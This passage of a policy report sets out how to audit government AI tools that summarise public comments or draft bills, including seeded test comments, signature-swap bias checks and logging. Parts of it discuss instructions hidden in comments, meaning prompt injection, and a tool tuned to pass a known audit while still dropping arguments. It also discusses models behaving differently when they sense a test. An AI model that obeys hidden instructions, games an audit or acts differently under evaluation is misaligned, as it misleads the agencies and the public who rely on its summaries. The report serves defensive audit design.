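Suppose three of the 10,000 comments mention frozen wellheads. A random sample of 300 leaves out any given comment 97% of the time, so it has about a 9% chance (1 − 0.97³) of including at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 6,300 comments.

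Common themes are far easier to find. Reading 59 randomly chosen comments gives a 95% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 5% of all comments. The Department for Transport built a calculator for CAT users that applies similar reasoning to estimate how many responses they must read to be about 95% confident that the tool missed no main theme. This is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but a model is least likely to miss the main themes.

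For rare arguments, the auditor can use a seeded test, which adds known comments to a copy of the docket and checks whether they appear correctly in the output. In this audit, people who know the subject write 100 arguments that would matter if they were true, each in three differently worded comments. Putting all 300 comments into one copy would noticeably change the docket, so the auditor makes ten copies with ten arguments in each. After each run, the auditor looks for the arguments in the labels, list of themes and summary to find the step at which any missing ones were lost.

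If 88 of the 100 arguments reach the summary intact, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's success rate on arguments like these runs from 80% to 93%. A pass mark is hard to set because one lost comment can be enough for a court to overturn a rule. The list of the 12 lost arguments may be more useful than the score. If nine of them were in scanned attachments, staff know to read the scanned attachments in the real docket themselves.

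The planted comments must be as awkward as real ones, with some misspelled and some not reaching their point until the third page. *Who Gets Heeded?* at first gave its model only the opening 1,400 characters of each comment, which cut off the text in 19% of the pairs. Raising the limit to 5,000 characters reduced that to 1% and changed the ratio of opposition to support by only 3.8%. But the first version would have missed a farmer's point about the ice if it began at character 1,500.

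The auditor should also plant decoys, which are comments that make an unusual point irrelevant to the rule. Without them, a tool could pass the audit by copying every unusual point into a summary too long to use.

People should do the scoring too. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model count how many reference points a set of summaries covers, with half a mark for partial coverage. Half marks may suit research on debates, but in a rulemaking, "wells can be hard to reach" should not earn half a mark for "nobody can draw a sample from December to February", because an agency could answer the vague version without dealing with the months. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also found that when ordinary language models rated summaries, their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4. There are only 100 arguments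 to score, so a person can read them all.

A seeded test covers only the arguments somebody thought to plant. Past dockets with known answers can help, as when Spangher and colleagues checked their software against the comments the FCC had cited by name. The seeded test also doesn't cover officials, who may delete a theme the tool kept. At least one of the ten copies should therefore go through the staff who normally edit the themes. They would know it was a test, but not which comments were planted.

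### Changing the name or the conclusion

To measure neutrality, the auditor writes 200 comments and makes two versions of each, identical except for the signature. A dairy association signs one and a farmer signs the other. The two versions go into separate copies of the docket, since de-duplication software would merge them if they were together. The results might look like this:

| | Farmer's version in the summary | Farmer's version missing |
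|---|---|---|
| **Association's version in the summary** | 150 | 24 |
| **Association's version missing** | 6 | 20 |

In 170 cases the name made no difference. If the other 30 differed only because of random variation between runs, they should split about evenly. A split as lopsided as 24 to 6 would happen by chance about once in 700 audits, so the tool fails this test. The auditor should also compare the length and wording of the two summaries, because a tool might keep both arguments but call the association's "evidence" and the farmer's a "concern".

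This works only for arguments whose strength doesn't depend on who makes them. A farmer is a better witness than a trade association for a claim like "my wellheads freeze", so a tool might be right to give her version more space.

To test whether a tool favours one stance, the auditor writes pairs of comments with the same facts but opposite conclusions. In one version, the commenter argues that $150 per test is too much for a small dairy, so the department should drop the rule. In the other, the commenter argues that $150 is a small price for safe water, so the department should keep it. The tool fails if one side's versions reach the summary noticeably more often. This test is less clean than changing only the signature, because the facts may support one conclusion better than the other. Using many pairs helps if the facts favour each side about equally often.

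The closest tests on government tools compared groups of real respondents. The Department for Transport found no evidence that CAT was systematically less accurate for any demographic group it could observe, and the British evaluators of Consult found the same for disability. These checks are useful, but the groups may have written about different things, which could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Changing only the signature on a comment avoids this problem because the text stays the same.

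### Reruns and simulated campaigns

To test robustness, an auditor first runs the same tool on the same docket ten times. The International Network warns that output can vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero, for example because of how a provider batches its requests. Suppose the point about ice has an 80% chance of reaching the summary on any one run. The chance that it reaches all ten summaries is only 11%. An argument that appears in only some runs counts as a failure, because the department will normally run the tool once.

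A tool that misses a planted argument once is likely to miss it again, so ten runs on 100 planted arguments provide less evidence than 1,000 separate tests. NIST has published a statistical method for such repeated measurements. NIST applied it to results from 22 leading models and found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The auditor also shuffles the comments and tries other models, as Najera and colleagues did, then sends the comments whose results differ to a person. These checks will not reveal a mistake that occurs in every run with every model.

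The auditor next simulates a campaign by having a model write 2,000 differently worded versions of one complaint about cost and adding them to the copies that already hold the planted arguments. The tool should report 2,000 comments making one claim. It can't verify whether the senders are real, so a higher count of opponents is not a failure. The tool fails if it presents the rewordings as many separate objections, or if adding them makes it omit other arguments. A drop in surviving arguments from 88 to 70 would mean that a campaign could keep other people's points from being reported without anyone deleting a comment.

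Auditors need to test separately whether the system follows instructions hidden in comments. If an auditor hides one in each of 20 comments and the system follows none of them, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14%. That limit applies only to the kinds of instructions the auditor tried, and an attacker could use others.

None of this can establish whether the people named on real comments sent them. An auditor has to ask them. For a report published in 2021, Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed people whose email addresses were attached to comments at ten federal agencies. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48% to 87% confirmed they had submitted the comment. MeriTalk reported that 5% to 30% said they had not.

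Some of those who denied it may have forgotten. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not reach the people who submitted them. The survey is still far better evidence than the five replies that Southern California's air district received.

### Auditing a drafting tool

The main danger with a drafting tool is that its draft will contain a policy decision nobody asked for. Suppose a legislator's office tells a model to "draft a bill giving small dairy farms tax relief for the cost of monthly well tests".

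The auditor starts with the log, which should record every prompt, output and edit, with the time and the person responsible. The Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability* recommends a similar register for decisions about building and running an AI system, showing what was decided, when, by whom and why. A register for a bill would show whether the wording "milks fewer than 100 cows", rather than "keeps fewer than 100 cows", came from a person or the model. A provision fails the audit if nobody can trace it to a person who chose or approved it. The log can't show whether that person understood the choice, and it omits anything that staff wrote with a chatbot on their own phones.

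Software can check every citation in a draft, so auditors don't need to sample them. A citation fails if the section doesn't exist, has been renumbered or doesn't match the draft's description of it. This check doesn't detect statutes that the draft should have cited but didn't.

Two reviewers then compare the draft with the instructions. They list every choice in the draft about who is covered, how much money is involved, what the deadlines and penalties are, and who decides disputes, and mark each one as requested or unrequested. An unrequested choice may be reasonable, since the bill has to define "small" somehow, but the tool fails if it doesn't point the choice out to the sponsor. The 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance would have failed this test.

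An auditor can look for such choices by giving the tool the same instruction 20 times. If the limit is 100 cows in some drafts and 150 in others, the sponsor can see that the question is open. A choice that turns up in all 20 drafts, such as a tax credit instead of a grant, is easier to mistake for standard practice. The auditor can also repeat the instruction, naming a Republican sponsor and then a Democratic one, and look for differences that neither requested.

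Finally, the auditor shows the draft and the instructions to opposing parties, here a dairy association and a clean-water group, and asks each to list unrequested provisions that would hurt it. Each has a motive to read closely that a neutral reviewer lacks. Complaints about policies the sponsor requested don't count. Both groups may overlook harm to others, such as a definition of "state" that excludes tribal nations. Draft bills are also usually confidential, so a legislature might have to run this test on old instructions.

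### Looking for AI in published documents

Outsiders seldom see prompts or logs, but they can examine what a government publishes. Atkinson and O'Bryan presented their pilot of this approach in July 2026, using an AI-text detector on ten US and Chinese sources. By that year, four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. One was *Military Review*, a US Army journal, where the detector flagged an average of 10% of each article's text.

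The pilot found no such signs in the Federal Register, but it analysed only the first 50,000 characters of any document, which cut short 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents. A rule's binding text normally comes after its preamble, so the detector may never have reached that text in long rules.

Atkinson and O'Bryan propose repeating their measurement of AI-written text every month on a fixed set of sources, with the rules for choosing documents set in advance. A rise would be a reason to search procurement records or interview officials. The measurements could also help check agencies' own AI inventories, which earlier audits found incomplete or inaccurate. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn against confident claims about any single document. A detector also doesn't measure whether a rule is well drafted.

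### Which tests have been run?

| Test | Status |
|---|---|
| Staff check the tool's theme labels | Run on live British consultations |
| Compare accuracy across groups of respondents | Run on real responses to British consultations |
| Ask named commenters whether they wrote | Run on live US dockets by GAO |
| Look for AI writing in published documents | Outside pilot by Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| Compare several models on one docket | Research on a closed US docket |
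| Plant rare arguments | Proposal |
| Swap signatures or conclusions in comments | Proposal |
| Simulate a campaign against a comment-reading tool | Proposal |
| Have opposing parties look for unrequested choices in AI drafts | Proposal |

Such a test is a proposal in the sense that no government appears to have published results from one on a tool it uses. Weiss's 2019 experiment put machine-written comments into a live docket, but it did not test how an agency's software would summarise them.

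### Who should do it, and what should they publish?

The teams that built Consult and CAT also evaluated them. They have published far more than most agencies, but they chose their own tests, and the published results don't include planted arguments. A contractor paid by the vendor has a similar conflict because it will want the next contract. GAO or an agency's inspector general is better placed to demand logs and can publish unfavorable findings, though neither could examine every docket. Universities and advocacy groups are independent of the agency but usually have no access.

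Auditors face different access problems in Britain and the United States. Makinson and colleagues have released the code for Consult, so anyone can run it, but British departments often publish a summary of a consultation instead of every response. In the United States, most comments are public, but the tools are not. If a US agency published its prompts, settings and model version, a university could do most of this audit without asking permission. That would probably improve accountability more than appointing any one auditor.

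Supporters and opponents of the rule could also each write half of the planted arguments and keep them sealed until the test begins. Both sides would have reason to make their arguments hard to summarise, and neither could complain later that the test had ignored its concerns.

The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model's version and provider, the code version, the prompts and all the settings. For a comment-reading tool, the records should also include any character limits or filters, the theme lists before and after officials edited them, and the results of both failed and successful tests.

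Current disclosures fall well short of that. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers how and when to update a record. Yet the record in *Consult*, from the British science and technology department (DSIT), describes a tool in early development with a few test users, though officials have since used the tool on consultations with tens of thousands of responses.

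In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) asked for comments on a draft method for designing AI assessments. The notice at least told people in advance that staff might use AI to summarise or analyse their comments, but it did not say which tool staff would use or how anyone would check it.

The planted comments should stay secret until the audit is over. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) warns that a known audit rule can become a target for optimisation, and recommends including a check that doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. A vendor that knew auditors would trace sentences to quotations could tune its tool to write only sentences that are easy to match to quotations, and the tool could still leave out the point about ice. A NIST programme offers a precedent for secrecy by testing models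 on data they have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

If a tool fails and the department rewrites its prompts, the auditor needs a new set of planted arguments. Otherwise the second score may only show that the department fixed the 12 known failures. The International Network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work is tuning a system on the same items used for its final score.

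### When the model changes

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. Vendors replace models often, and the International Network notes that the same model can have materially different abilities when run by different providers. A provider may reduce the amount of text the model can take in, or compress the model to save computing power, and the change may be hard to see in average scores.

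When the vendor updates the model, the auditor should compare the results argument by argument, because the total can stay almost the same even if the tool finds different arguments. Suppose the tool found 88 of the 100 planted arguments before the update and 87 after it. It may have lost ten arguments that it used to find and gained nine others, in which case a summary of the real docket could also have changed a good deal.

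The department can ask for a contract that fixes the model version until the final rule is published. It can also rerun a small private set of test comments on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. A lawsuit may come years later, when the vendor no longer offers that model and nobody can repeat the run. The saved logs would then be the only way to find out what the model did with the farmer's letter.

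### When the model notices the test

A model may also behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. For example, it might process each comment more carefully than it would in normal use. The International Network recommends reporting any remarks in which a model mentions that it may be under evaluation, but cautions that the absence of such remarks doesn't prove the model detected no signs of a test.

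AI systems are less likely to recognize seeded tests than most other tests, because more than 99% of each copy of the docket is real and the planted comments arrive in the usual format. A simulated campaign of 2,000 letters is much easier to spot, as are two versions of one comment in the same batch. The auditor can remove obvious clues, such as file names containing "test", and search the logs for signs that the system treated the material as a possible test.

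The department can also test the tool on rare arguments that staff have found by hand in the real docket. If the tool kept 88% of the planted arguments but only 60% of the real ones, either the planted ones were too easy or the model handled them differently. Either way, the department should rely on the lower figure.
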